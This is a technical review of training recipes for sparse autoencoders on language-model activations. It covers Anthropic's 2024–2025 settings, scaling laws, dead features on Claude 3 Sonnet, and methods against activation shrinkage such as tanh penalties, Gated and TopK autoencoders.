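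Scaling by a single constant also can't separate the part of a vector that varies from the part that is the same on every token. Simon and colleagues define γ as the length of the average vector divided by the size of the variation around it, and scaling every vector by the same factor leaves γ unchanged. After scaling, the varying part has a typical length of $\sqrt{n}/\sqrt{1+\gamma^2}$, which is 71% of $\sqrt{n}$ at γ = 1 but only 10% at γ = 10. The decoder's bias can reproduce the constant part without any penalty, so at γ = 10 the penalty on the features is about ten times as strong, relative to the variation they have to explain, as it would be on centered data. Simon and colleagues put γ below 1 for GPT-2 and at about 15 for AlphaFold3, so this is mainly a concern outside language models.

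*Llama Scope* (2024), a collection of autoencoders for the open model Llama-3.1-8B, adopted the same constant. Stevens recommends it for TopK autoencoders too, so that the number of active features, $k$, means the same thing across models. That reason applies poorly to TopK, because rescaling the data doesn't change which scores are highest. A fixed scale can still make learning rates and other settings easier to reuse.

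### The April 2024 results

Anthropic published results for nine runs on small models, including the three one-layer runs described earlier. All nine used 131,072 features, 200,000 training steps and batches of 4,096 vectors.

| Source of activations | λ | L0 | Sum of activations | Normalized MSE | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer model, MLP | 2 | 99.6 | 17.2 | 0.031 | 98.3% |
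| | 5 | 38.7 | 11.6 | 0.066 | 96.4% |
| | 10 | 20.1 | 7.1 | 0.131 | 91.4% |
| Four-layer model, MLP | 2 | 264.0 | 95.0 | 0.068 | 96.8% |
| | 5 | 69.9 | 56.9 | 0.125 | 92.9% |
| | 10 | 26.5 | 39.4 | 0.185 | 88.4% |
| Four-layer model, residual stream | 2 | 81.6 | 30.4 | 0.095 | 95.7% |
| | 5 | 33.2 | 19.1 | 0.163 | 90.4% |
| | 10 | 8.7 | 12.5 | 0.255 | 83.9% |

As λ increases, each further active feature removed lowers loss recovered by more. On the MLP layer of the four-layer model, raising λ from 2 to 5 removes 194 active features per token and lowers loss recovered by 3.9 percentage points. Raising it from 5 to 10 removes only 43 more and lowers loss recovered by another 4.5 points, which is about five times as much per feature removed. The same ratio is about nine on the one-layer model and between two and three on the residual stream.

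Raising λ mostly eliminates weak features. Between λ = 2 and λ = 10 on the four-layer MLP, the L0 falls by a factor of ten, but the sum of activations falls by a factor of only 2.4. The average active feature is therefore about four times as strong at λ = 10, even though a higher λ also shrinks the remaining activations.

The table also shows that the same λ can produce very different sparsity even after the data is scaled. At λ = 2, the L0 is 82 on the residual stream of the four-layer model and 264 on its MLP layer. Comparing the loss recovered across these two can be misleading, because deleting the residual stream usually does far more damage than deleting one MLP layer. The same percentage can therefore correspond to a much larger absolute increase in loss on the residual stream.

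Anthropic suggested λ = 5 as a reasonable default. This value doesn't stand out in the table, which has only one run per setting and no measure of interpretability. In the same update, the team wrote that it ultimately chose λ based on which features were most useful for later analysis.

### The starting weights in April 2024

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues used the default random initialization of the software library PyTorch, so a feature's encoder direction and decoder column were initially unrelated. The April recipe draws each decoder column in a random direction, usually with a length of about 0.1, which Anthropic set "in an unprincipled way" based on the number of inputs and features. It then copies the columns into the encoder, so that $W_e = W_d^T$ at the start of training. Training can then change the two separately.

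Copying the decoder columns into the encoder makes every feature at least slightly useful from the first step. A feature fires when its encoder direction has a positive dot product with the input. If its decoder column points in the same direction, adding a little of that column brings the reconstruction closer to the input. If the two directions were independent, adding the column would be as likely to move the reconstruction away from the input as toward it. Many of the features that almost never fired in 2023 lacked this alignment.

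The size of the initial reconstruction depends on the number of features. A rough estimate, which Anthropic did not publish, follows from symmetry. Let the columns be $\mathbf{d}_i = r\mathbf{u}_i$, where $r$ is their length and $\mathbf{u}_i$ is a random direction. With zero biases, the reconstruction is

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = r^2\sum_{i=1}^{m}\text{ReLU}(\mathbf{u}_i\cdot\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{u}_i$$

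Without the ReLU, each term would average $\mathbf{x}/n$, because a random direction captures on average one $n$-th of a vector. ReLU removes the half of the cases in which the dot product is negative, and by symmetry these contribute as much as the other half. The total is therefore

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} \approx \frac{r^2m}{2n}\,\mathbf{x}$$

This average leaves out a random part, whose relative size is about $\sqrt{2n/m}$, or 9% for $m = 131{,}072$ features and $n = 512$ inputs. The next table applies the estimate to 512 inputs.

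| Features | Output as a multiple of the input, $r$ = 0.1 | Squared error relative to the squared input | Column length at which output matches input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.04 | 0.92 | 0.5 |
| 131,072 | 1.28 | 0.09 | 0.088 |
| 1,048,576 | 10.2 | 85 | 0.031 |
| 4,194,304 | 41 | about 1,600 | 0.016 |

The error falls until the output matches the input, at about 100,000 features, and then rises steeply. This fits Anthropic's report that reconstruction loss at initialization increased with the number of features. The team thought this increase might cause problems in very large autoencoders. Shorter columns help, but at 4 million features even a length of 0.05, the shortest in Anthropic's range, gives an output ten times too large.

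An output that is too large could also kill features. The error vector then points away from the input, so the squared error pushes down the score of every feature that fires, even before the L1 penalty has any effect. Moderate overshoot seems harmless, though. In *Gemma Scope*, DeepMind also started the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, but with columns of length one. By the same estimate, the initial output is then $m/2n$ times the input, or four times the input for an autoencoder with eight features per input dimension.

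Initializing the encoder as a copy of the decoder has become common, and Anthropic did this for the Gated and TopK autoencoders it tested in June 2024. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) instead initializes the encoder randomly and sets the decoder to its transpose, with columns rescaled to unit length. At most 3 of the 16,384 features in each run were dead at its recorded checkpoints, though an extra loss term for dead features also helped keep that number low.

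### The January 2025 changes

In January 2025, Anthropic kept the shared directions but made the encoder smaller:

$$W_e = \frac{n}{m}W_d^T$$

It draws every decoder weight uniformly between $-1/\sqrt{n}$ and $1/\sqrt{n}$, which gives columns with a length of about 0.58, so that $r^2$ is about 1/3. Multiplying the earlier estimate by $n/m$ gives

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} \approx \frac{n}{m}\cdot\frac{r^2m}{2n}\,\mathbf{x} = \frac{r^2}{2}\,\mathbf{x} \approx \frac{1}{6}\,\mathbf{x}$$

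The number of features cancels out. An autoencoder with 4 million features would start with the same output as one with 4,096, and with a squared error of about 0.69 times the squared input. (An earlier version of the update mistakenly gave the range as $-1/n$ to $1/n$. For 512 inputs, anyone who followed it would have started with columns 22.6 times too short.)

The figure of 1/6 assumes ReLU and zero biases, whereas the January recipe uses JumpReLU and nonzero encoder biases. It sets each bias by running a sample of the data through the autoencoder and choosing the value at which the feature fires on a fraction 10,000/$m$ of the inputs. This makes about 10,000 features active on each input, whatever the value of $m$. With the zero biases of April 2024, about half of all features would be active at the start, or roughly 65,000 out of 131,072.

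Anthropic thought these biases were important for avoiding dead features. Simon and colleagues later described how a large average vector can hold some features' scores below zero on every input. Fitting the biases to the data compensates for this, so every feature fires at the chosen rate at the start of training. The April recipe used zero biases and no centering, so it did not compensate for the average vector.

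Stevens also describes a suggestion, which he attributes to Anthropic and Pierre Peigne, to take the starting directions from the data. Each encoder vector starts as a blend of a random vector and a randomly chosen activation vector with the average subtracted. The suggested share of data is 80% for sparse autoencoders and 40% for one kind of crosscoder, a related design that can cover several layers at once. Activation vectors cluster in some directions, so features that start there should be useful sooner. Resampling had already used the same idea for dead features.

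### The training schedule

The main settings changed considerably between the three recipes.

| | October 2023 | April 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 8,192 | 2,048 or 4,096 | 32,768 |
| Training steps | 1 million | 200,000 by default | Varies |
| Learning rate | Chosen by sweep | 0.00005 by default | 0.0002 by default |
| Learning rate decay | None | To zero over the last 20% | To zero over the last 20% |
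| Increase in sparsity coefficient | None reported | Over the first 5% | Over the whole run |
| Limit on gradient length | None reported | 1 | 1 |

In both later recipes, Anthropic adjusted the learning rate and the number of steps using scaling laws, so the defaults are only starting points.

With the April defaults, an autoencoder trains on 0.41 or 0.82 billion activation vectors, compared with 8.2 billion in 2023. The cut is surprising because Bricken and colleagues had stressed that more data gave sharper features. A feature that fires on one token in a million appears about 820 times in the larger April dataset, compared with about 8,200 times in the 2023 one. Anthropic tuned the new recipe to lower the average loss, which such a rare feature hardly affects. A shorter run could therefore reach an equally low loss and still miss rare features. The update doesn't compare the features from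 short and long runs.

Increasing λ gradually matters most for features that haven't yet found a useful direction. When the data has length $\sqrt{n}$, the input's component along a random direction is roughly standard normal. Early in training, the reconstruction is small, so the error is close to the input. At λ = 5, the error component must exceed 2.5 to outweigh the penalty. This happens on only about 1.2% of the inputs on which a random feature fires, so the full penalty would push the feature down on nearly 99% of them. At λ = 0.5, the threshold is 0.25, and the penalty pushes the feature down on about 20%. In a run of 200,000 steps, λ reaches 0.5 at step 1,000 and 5 at step 10,000.

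Rare features benefit less from delaying the full penalty. The first 10,000 steps cover 41 million vectors at the larger batch size, so a feature that fires once in a million tokens will fire about 41 times before the full penalty applies, and one that fires once in 10 million will fire about four times.

DeepMind also raised λ over the first 10,000 steps for *Gemma Scope*, with batches of 4,096, which comes to the same 41 million vectors. *Llama Scope* used a TopK-style limit on the number of active features instead of a penalty. When the limit was fixed, some features didn't activate until halfway through training. Its developers lowered the limit gradually over the first 10% of steps and compared this with Anthropic's increase in λ. The delayed activation suggests that strong sparsity at the start leaves features idle even without an L1 penalty.

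By January 2025, Anthropic was raising the sparsity coefficient throughout the run, as *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also does. The coefficient reaches its final value only at the last step, when Anthropic's learning rate has fallen to zero. Because the autoencoder never trains for long at the stated value, that value isn't directly comparable to the same coefficient in a run with a short increase.

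There is less agreement about the learning rate. Anthropic's later recipes lower it at the end of the run, although lowering it had brought no gain in 2023. *Llama Scope* raises it over the first 10,000 steps and lowers it over the last fifth of the run. For *Gemma Scope*, DeepMind started at a tenth of the full rate and raised it over 1,000 steps. According to Stevens, OpenAI didn't lower its rate. None of these teams reported a comparison that would settle which schedule works best for L1 autoencoders.

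Anthropic believed that its April batches were below the critical batch size, beyond which larger batches stop making training much more efficient. It said the same about the batches of 32,768 in January 2025, so the April batches may have been well below the critical size. Smaller batches had been associated with more dead features in 2023, but the April runs ended with few.

Gradient clipping limits the gradient's length, which protects the Adam optimizer from unusually large gradients. At Anthropic's setting, Adam's average of squared gradients covers roughly the last 1,000 steps, so one enormous gradient would make the updates too small for a long time. Very large autoencoders are especially likely to produce such gradients at the start of training if their initial output is many times too large. Anthropic suggested in April 2024 that a better initialization might make clipping unnecessary,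 but kept the same limit when it changed the initialization in January 2025.

### Beta1 and pruning

In February 2024, Anthropic listed several changes that had improved its training. Two of them concerned Adam's beta1 setting and pruning (removing features that contribute little). In March, it withdrew both, along with ghost grads, for the same reason.

Beta1, which sets how long Adam keeps acting on past gradients, could matter for rare features. With batches of 4,096 tokens, a feature that fires on one token in 100,000 appears in about one batch in 24. With beta1 at 0.99, a gradient that lowers the feature's score would keep lowering it through many batches in which the feature doesn't fire, and could help to stop it from ever firing again.

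DeepMind researchers who retested the February changes found that setting beta1 to 0 usually improved the trade-off between L0 and loss recovered. At the three places they tested in a two-layer model, a beta1 of 0 never did worse than 0.99, so they made 0 their default.

Anthropic also tested letting decoder columns have any length up to one instead of fixing their length at one. The L1 penalty should push the columns of useful features up to the limit, but not those of features that contribute little, so a short column could mark a feature as a candidate for removal. With a small amount of weight decay, which steadily shrinks weights, the columns split into a group close to length one and a shorter group. The split roughly matched how much the features contributed to reconstruction, but loosening the limit made the autoencoders neither better nor worse.

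Anthropic's April recipe uses a beta1 of 0.9, a common default between the two values it had compared. DeepMind still used 0 for *Gemma Scope* in August 2024, while *Llama Scope* used 0.9 two months later. Both teams trained large collections of working autoencoders, which suggests that beta1 matters little once the rest of the setup works well.

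## Tuning by loss and scaling up to Claude 3 Sonnet

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues compared settings mainly by reading features and plotting histograms of feature density, though they also watched the total training loss. By April 2024, Anthropic was tuning its recipe by that loss, which gave the team a single number to minimize and a way to plan training runs that were too expensive to repeat.

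### The rule for accepting a change

In its April update, Anthropic wrote that it was generally excited by changes that consistently lowered the loss by at least 1%, or that simplified training at roughly equal loss. The researchers looked at the loss across several values of λ, numbers of features and sizes of language model, on both MLP layers and the residual stream. Consistency matters because a 1% difference between two runs could easily be chance.

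Templeton and colleagues add that the team regularly repeated a standard set of baseline runs. The team used these as controls for new experiments and to detect code changes that had accidentally made training worse. It adopted the penalty weighted by decoder norm through this process. Trenton Bricken proposed the penalty and tried it in a related project, and two colleagues then confirmed that it improved these autoencoders too.

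The rule works only for runs with the same λ. The next table scores April's three one-layer runs with different values of λ. Anthropic published only normalized errors, so the scores are based on the assumptions that the layer has 512 neurons, like the 2023 model, and that the errors are relative to an average squared length of about 512.

| λ in training | Squared error + 2 × L1 | Squared error + 5 × L1 | Squared error + 10 × L1 |
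|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 102 | 188 |
| 5 | 57 | 92 | 150 |
| 10 | 81 | 103 | 138 |

Each run was trained to minimize the loss with its own λ as the L1 weight. If all runs are scored with a weight of 5, the run with λ = 5 will therefore normally score best, so the scores can't show whether 5 was a good choice.

### Why the team distrusted L0

Anthropic advised caution with plots of error against L0 because L0 could be unstable. In some cases, halving the number of features and doubling the training time cut L0 by 30% while changing the MSE and L1 by less than 1%.

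This can happen because L0 counts a barely active feature the same as a strong one. Suppose 100 features are active on a typical token, and the weakest 30 supply 1% of the total activation. If those 30 switch off, L0 falls by 30% but L1 by only 1%, and the reconstruction hardly changes. Templeton and colleagues similarly found that rounding weak activations down to zero in Claude 3 Sonnet's features could make the features more specific without adding much reconstruction error.

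The drop in L0 may have been real, though. Training half as many features for twice as many steps uses the same compute, so one of the two runs reached nearly the same loss with 30% fewer active features, without using more compute. Many researchers would prefer that run, but judged by loss alone, the two are about equal.

*Sparse but Wrong* argues that L0 affects which features an autoencoder learns. If L0 is too low, the autoencoder mixes correlated features to improve its reconstruction, and if it is too high, training finds degenerate solutions that also mix features. A 30% change in L0 could therefore matter, though probably less if it came only from very weak activations.

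### Scaling laws for dictionaries

Anthropic had a single number to minimize, so it could use scaling laws, which developers already used to plan the training of language models. This means fitting trends to many small runs and extrapolating them to a large one. The team first tried this on the residual stream of a four-layer transformer, then on Claude 3 Sonnet.

The compute for a run is proportional to the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps, if the input dimension and batch size stay the same. Doubling the features doubles the size of the encoder and decoder, and doubling the steps doubles the number of vectors that pass through them. A given budget can therefore pay for a large dictionary trained briefly or a small one trained for longer. To find the best split, the team proceeded as follows:

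1. Train autoencoders with many combinations of features and steps, keeping the learning rate, batch size and other settings fixed.
2. For each compute budget, find the combination with the lowest loss.
3. Fit power laws to the lowest loss, the best number of features and the best number of steps, as functions of compute.
4. Try several learning rates at the best combinations for different budgets, and fit a power law to the best rate.
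5. Extrapolate these trends to larger runs.

If $C$ is the compute, $m$ the number of features and $T$ the number of steps, the fitted trends have the form

$$C \propto mT, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{best}} \propto C^{-\alpha}, \qquad m_{\text{best}} \propto C^{p}, \qquad T_{\text{best}} \propto C^{q}$$

On Claude 3 Sonnet, all of these were approximately power laws over the range the team tested. The best learning rate fell as compute grew. The best number of features grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps, though Templeton and colleagues warned that this might change at higher compute budgets.

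Because compute is proportional to features times steps, $p$ and $q$ must add up to 1, so $p$ was somewhat above ½. If $p$ were 0.55, for example, ten times the compute would mean 3.5 times as many features and 2.8 times as many steps. Larger dictionaries would then train on less data per feature, since one with 32 times as many features would get only about 17 times as much data.

This seems to conflict with another estimate in the same paper. If an autoencoder needs a fixed number of examples of each concept to learn it, the amount of training data it needs grows in proportion to the number of features. Minimizing the loss for a given compute budget may therefore leave too little data for the rarest features.

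Gao and colleagues at OpenAI faced a related problem when they trained TopK autoencoders until the error stopped improving. The number of tokens needed grew only as the number of features raised to a power of about 0.6 on GPT-2 small and 0.65 on GPT-4. They noted that this trend must eventually break, because otherwise the number of tokens per feature would approach zero.

They also applied Anthropic's method and found that the MSE followed a power law in compute, except in their smallest runs. But they called the method "arguably unprincipled" for autoencoders. A lower prediction loss is useful in a language model because people usually want the model for its predictions, whereas they train an autoencoder for its features, and a larger dictionary can reach a lower error more easily even if its features are no better. In practice, the researchers would train for longer than the method recommends,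 but not to convergence.

Anthropic's method also doesn't distinguish the number of training steps from the amount of data, because each autoencoder saw every activation vector only once. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov separate the two in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*. They found that quality depends mainly on the number of different vectors, and that beyond a fairly small number, repeating stored vectors works about as well as collecting new ones. Bricken and colleagues had found in 2023 that avoiding repetition was important. The results may differ because of the type of autoencoder, since the newer work tested TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU but apparently not the L1 design.

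### The three runs on Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic trained three autoencoders on the residual stream at the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, all with λ = 5. The team used the scaling laws to choose the number of training steps for the largest one. It also used them to narrow the range of learning rates, then picked the rate in that range with the lowest loss. The table shows the share of features that did not activate over 10 million tokens, and the implied number of live features.

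| Features | Dead | Live features | Live features among those added since the previous size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million | |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | 54% |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million | 31% |

The largest dictionary has 32 times as many features as the smallest, but only about 11 times as many live ones. Nearly 22 million of its features used memory and computation without contributing to the reconstruction.

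In April, Anthropic had reported that fewer than 1% of features were dead, and that it could scale dictionaries to "single digit millions without issues" across various transformer sizes. The run with 4 million features was within that range and used the same definition of a dead feature, yet more than a third of its features were dead. On Claude 3 Sonnet, the April result held only roughly, and only for the smallest dictionary. The team expected that better training could reduce the number of dead features, but it didn't identify the cause.

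One possible cause of the dead features is the initialization, which Anthropic had already named as a potential problem for very large dictionaries. Anthropic doesn't disclose the size of Claude 3 Sonnet. If its residual stream had 4,096 dimensions and the decoder columns started at length 0.1, then by the earlier estimate the initial output would be 1.3, 5 and 41 times the input for the three dictionary sizes. The share of dead features also rises with dictionary size, but any cause that gets worse with size would produce the same pattern.

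Some of the features may also have been rare instead of dead, though rarity is unlikely to explain most of the 22 million. In the largest dictionary, the rarest concepts that had a good chance of getting their own feature appeared about once in 12 million tokens. A feature that fires that rarely has a 43% chance of not firing in 10 million tokens.

Low death rates are possible at this scale. The largest autoencoder that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4 had 16 million features, of which 7% were dead. That left about 15 million live features, more than Anthropic got from a dictionary twice as large. Gao and colleagues used a TopK autoencoder with an extra loss term for dead features, and they trained it on a different language model, so the comparison doesn't show which of these differences lowered the death rate.

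In all three Claude 3 Sonnet autoencoders, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The average live feature in the largest dictionary therefore fired on fewer than one token in 39,000. The unexplained variance, up to 35%, was high compared with April's small models. At λ = 5, for example, the autoencoder trained on the four-layer model's residual stream had a normalized error of 16% with only 33 active features. Gao and colleagues similarly found that larger language models need larger autoencoders to reach the same error at a fixed number of active features.

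### Whether the larger dictionaries were better

Templeton and colleagues confirmed that the loss fell as they trained larger autoencoders, but they treated lower loss only as a proxy for finding interpretable features. They had Claude 3 Opus explain 100 random features and 100 random neurons and predict their activations on new text. The features were significantly more interpretable on average. This supports the recipe as a whole, but it doesn't show that tuning by loss beat any other way of tuning, because they compared the features only with neurons.

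To test how coverage changed with dictionary size, the team took 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and checked which had a feature of their own. Larger dictionaries had features for rarer concepts. In each dictionary, a concept was more likely than not to have a feature if its frequency was above a threshold slightly below one divided by the number of live features. When the team rescaled the frequencies by the number of live features, the curves of the chance of having a feature against frequency nearly overlapped for the three dictionaries.

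This is good evidence that the larger runs found real additional concepts, because the training loss contains no information about elements or cities. It also means the number of live features measures a dictionary's size better than the total number does. By this measure, the largest autoencoder has 12 million features, though training it took as much compute as training a dictionary with 34 million.

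The dictionary was still far from complete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them. Rarer concepts need larger dictionaries, so a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with around a billion live features. They thought that finding all the features in every layer with current methods would take much more compute than training Claude 3 Sonnet.

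### How far the loss can stand in for interpretability

Anthropic's main argument for using the loss was that, in its experience, dictionaries with a low loss at λ = 5 tended to have interpretable features, a better L0 and fewer dead or otherwise degenerate features. In April, the team also reported qualitatively similar scaling results with other weights on the L1 term, and with L0 in place of L1. These results make it less likely that the trends depend on one particular formula, but they don't show that any of the formulas tracks interpretability.

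In August 2024, Anthropic compared many automated interpretability measures with the loss while varying the number of features and the amount of training data. It wrote that it had a "strong prior" that a lower loss meant better features, and it kept three measures that reliably tracked the loss. Because Anthropic selected the three on that basis, they aren't independent evidence that a lower loss means better features. The comparison does show that some reasonable measures of interpretability improve as the loss falls, at least within one type of autoencoder.

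Anthropic wrote in its April update that it had focused on lowering the loss without addressing the fact that loss isn't the ultimate objective, and that the link between loss and useful features might break down at sufficient scale. Templeton and colleagues had "little confidence" that their measure was optimal. They wrote that it wasn't clear how to balance error against sparsity, or how they would know if they had done it well.

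The loss is also likely to be misleading because it gives very little weight to rare features. A feature that fires on one token in a million and lowers the loss on that token by 20 lowers the average loss by only 0.00002. In the one-layer run with λ = 5, where the total loss was about 92 by the estimate above, removing 45,000 such features, a third of the dictionary, would raise the loss by less than 1%.

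The loss also rewards features that are too specific, as in the earlier example of "the in physics". The triangle inequality implies that the total length of the vectors a set of features adds can't be less than the length of their sum. Leaving out the decoder's bias, the lowest possible loss on an input of length $a$, for $a$ above λ/2, is therefore

$$\min_{\hat{\mathbf{x}}}\Big(\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2\Big) = \lambda a - \frac{\lambda^2}{4}$$

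An autoencoder reaches this minimum with a single feature that points exactly along the input. With unlimited features, the best dictionary by this measure would have a feature for every direction in the data, and such a dictionary would explain nothing. Gao and colleagues make the same point about TopK autoencoders that allow only one active feature. A falling loss in larger dictionaries is therefore weak evidence by itself, and the coverage test is more convincing.

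Comparing methods by a loss that includes the L1 penalty favors methods designed to minimize that penalty. Suppose an input has length 10 and a feature points exactly along it. At λ = 5, L1 training gives the feature an activation of 7.5, for a squared error of 6.25 and a penalty of 37.5, or 43.75 in total. A method that gives the correct activation of 10 has no error but a penalty of 50. Anthropic's loss is therefore 14% higher for the accurate method, even though both methods use the same single feature.

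The April update listed shrinkage as an area for improvement, but its rule for accepting changes would have counted against a method that removed it. MSE has the opposite bias because, as Anthropic pointed out in June 2024, a method that reduces shrinkage can lower MSE significantly without changing the underlying features. The L1 loss is a fairer guide for changes that don't alter the objective, such as a new initialization, learning rate or schedule, and most of the April changes were of this kind.

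## Shrinkage and the methods that avoid it

The L1 penalty grows with a feature's activation, so training produces activations that are too small. In 2024, several research teams published methods that keep weak features at zero without shrinking strong ones.

### Shrinkage for a single feature

Take an input made up of one feature with true size $a$, and a decoder column of length one that points exactly along it. If the feature's activation is $f$, the loss is

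$$(a-f)^2 + \lambda f$$

Its slope with respect to $f$ is $-2(a-f)+\lambda$, which is zero at $f = a - \lambda/2$. If $a$ is below λ/2, the slope is positive even at $f = 0$, so the best choice is to leave the feature off. Together, the two cases give

$$f = \max\left(0,\ a - \frac{\lambda}{2}\right)$$

At λ = 5, the L1 penalty lowers every active feature's activation by 2.5, no matter how often the feature fires. A feature with a true size of 10 gets an activation of 7.5, one with a size of 3 gets 0.5, and one with a size of 2 gets 0.

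The derivation assumes that only one feature is present and that the encoder is ideal, meaning that it can output the best activation for every input. With several features, the loss per feature depends on how much their columns overlap. If two features are active and their columns have a cosine similarity of ρ, each loses

$$\frac{\lambda}{2(1+\rho)}$$

At λ = 5 and ρ = 0.8, that is about 1.4 instead of 2.5.

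Overlap of this kind must be common in real autoencoders. If all the active columns were perpendicular, shrinkage would add 6.25 to the squared error for each active feature at λ = 5. Anthropic's April 2024 run on the one-layer model had about 39 active features per token, so shrinkage would add about 240 in total. The reported error was only about 34, on the same assumptions about scale as before.

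Statisticians know shrinkage from the Lasso, a regression method with an L1 penalty. Its name stands for "least absolute shrinkage and selection operator". Shrinkage and selection both come from the penalty's constant slope, which pushes strong activations toward zero as hard as weak ones.

### Correcting the activations after training

*Fixing Feature Suppression in SAEs* (Wright and Sharkey, 2024) measured shrinkage in autoencoders trained on Pythia-70M, a small open language model with six layers. In every layer but the last, the reconstructions were on average less than 90% as long as the inputs. Some of this gap comes from features the reconstructions miss, rather than from shrinkage. Even an unbiased reconstruction that captures 80% of the input's squared length is only about 89% as long as the input.

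They then tried to repair the trained autoencoders. They froze the encoder, gave each feature a scaling factor $s_i$, and continued training without a sparsity penalty:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_d + \sum_i s_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Since the encoder doesn't change, the same features fire on the same tokens. The table shows averages over the six layers. The reconstructions increased perplexity, a measure of how badly the language model predicts text, and the last column shows how much of that increase the repair removed.

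| What they trained | Reduction in MSE | Reduction in added perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling factors only | 6% | 16% |
| Scaling factors, decoder columns and decoder bias | 9% | 24% |

In the first five layers, the second version raised the relative length of the reconstructions from 0.84–0.89 to 0.92–0.98. The decoder columns barely changed direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.983 to the originals. Versions that also trained any part of the encoder made far more features fire, because the loss didn't penalize feature activity.

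A single scaling factor can't undo shrinkage exactly. In the example above, 7.5 needs a factor of 1.33 to return to 10, but 0.5 needs a factor of 6 to return to 3. A reader of the post asked why the method didn't add the missing constant back instead. That would work if the columns were perpendicular, and the activation would jump from 0 to λ/2 when the feature switched on.

The scaling factors partly matched the derivation. Weak features needed larger factors than strong ones, as expected if all features lose a similar amount. But frequent features also needed larger factors than rare ones, which the derivation doesn't explain. Rare features may have a larger share of accidental activations, caused by interference from similar features, and scaling those up would add error.

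Later experiments by Gao and colleagues suggest that shrinkage explains only part of the extra error in L1 autoencoders. They kept the set of active features and the decoder fixed, and searched for the activations that gave the lowest error. The search raised activations on average in L1 autoencoders, but made smaller changes with no upward bias in TopK autoencoders. The improved activations closed only part of the gap in error between the two designs.

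DeepMind found much the same in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, the conference version of its April 2024 paper on Gated autoencoders. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues froze an L1 autoencoder trained on a one-layer model, then learned a new scale and shift for each feature's activation. This removed the shrinkage but gave only a small part of the Gated design's advantage. The rest apparently came from better encoder and decoder directions, which require changing the penalty during training because correcting the activations can't provide them.

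### The tanh penalty

In February 2024, Anthropic reported on a penalty that levels off for strong activations. The team believed that shrinkage was partly responsible for its autoencoders recovering less of the MLP layer's loss than it had hoped. For an activation $x$, the new penalty was

$$\frac{A}{B}\tanh(Bx)$$

The function comes from *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (Hurley and Rickard, 2008), which lists it among many ways to measure how sparse a vector is. Its slope is $A$ at zero, the same as an L1 penalty's with λ = $A$, and falls toward zero as the activation grows. The penalty therefore pushes weakly active features toward zero about as hard as L1 does, but barely pushes strongly active ones. Because it levels off at $A/B$, it adds nearly the same amount for each strongly active feature, almost like a count of them.

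With $A$ = 5 and $B$ = 1, the best activations for features of size 10, 3 and 2 are 10.00, 2.97 and 0. The L1 penalty with the same slope at zero gives 7.5, 0.5 and 0.

The features were hard to interpret despite the better L0 and loss recovered. Anthropic traced this to features that fire very often. Training produced many more of these than with an L1 penalty, and the most frequent fired on over 10% of tokens. The team varied $A$ and $B$ over wide ranges and tried small changes to the architecture, but neither fixed the problem.

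The team considered the theory that the L1 penalty works partly because it also penalizes features where they are strongly active. In the simplest version, the effect depends on the total push toward lower activations that a feature receives over training. A frequent, strong feature would receive a large total push from L1 and a small one from tanh. A large enough tanh penalty should then eliminate the frequent features. It didn't, so the team rejected this version and had no other explanation. It set the tanh penalty aside and pointed to Wright and Sharkey's fine-tuning as more promising.

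### Gated autoencoders

Google DeepMind's Gated autoencoder keeps the L1 penalty but applies it only to the decision about whether a feature is on. The encoder computes two scores for each feature. The gate score $g_i$ decides whether the feature fires, and the magnitude score $m_i$ decides how strongly:

$$f_i = \begin{cases}\text{ReLU}(m_i) & \text{if } g_i > 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

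Both scores use the same encoder direction, so the design needs only two extra numbers per feature. One rescales the direction for the magnitude score, and the other gives that score its own bias. Training with separate directions performed slightly worse.

The loss has three terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}(\mathbf{f})\|_2^2 + \lambda\sum_i \text{ReLU}(g_i) + \|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{frozen}}(\text{ReLU}(\mathbf{g}))\|_2^2$$

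The last two terms are the ordinary L1 loss, with the gate scores in place of the activations, so the gate scores shrink as usual. At λ = 5, features of size 10, 3 and 2 have ideal gate scores of 7.5, 0.5 and 0. But the autoencoder only checks whether a gate score is positive. The magnitude scores depend on the first term, which contains no penalty, so the final activations are 10, 3 and 0.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested Gated autoencoders on a one-layer model, Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B. At many of the sites they tested in these models, Gated autoencoders needed half as many active features as L1 autoencoders to reach the same loss recovered, and their reconstructions had almost no shrinkage. The team gave the L1 autoencoders 50% more features, so they were at no disadvantage in compute.

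In a largely blinded study, raters judged 342 features as interpretable, maybe interpretable or not interpretable. On a scale from 0 to 2, the Gated features scored 0.13 higher on average, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. This result rules out the kind of collapse in interpretability that Anthropic saw with tanh, but it doesn't show an improvement.

The extra reconstruction increases the compute for each training update by 50%, although total training time usually rises by much less. Researchers still have to find a suitable λ by trial and error, and an L1 penalty still determines which features fire.

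### TopK autoencoders

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI removed the penalty in June 2024. Their encoder keeps the $k$ highest scores for each token and sets the rest to zero:

$$\mathbf{f} = \text{TopK}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2$$

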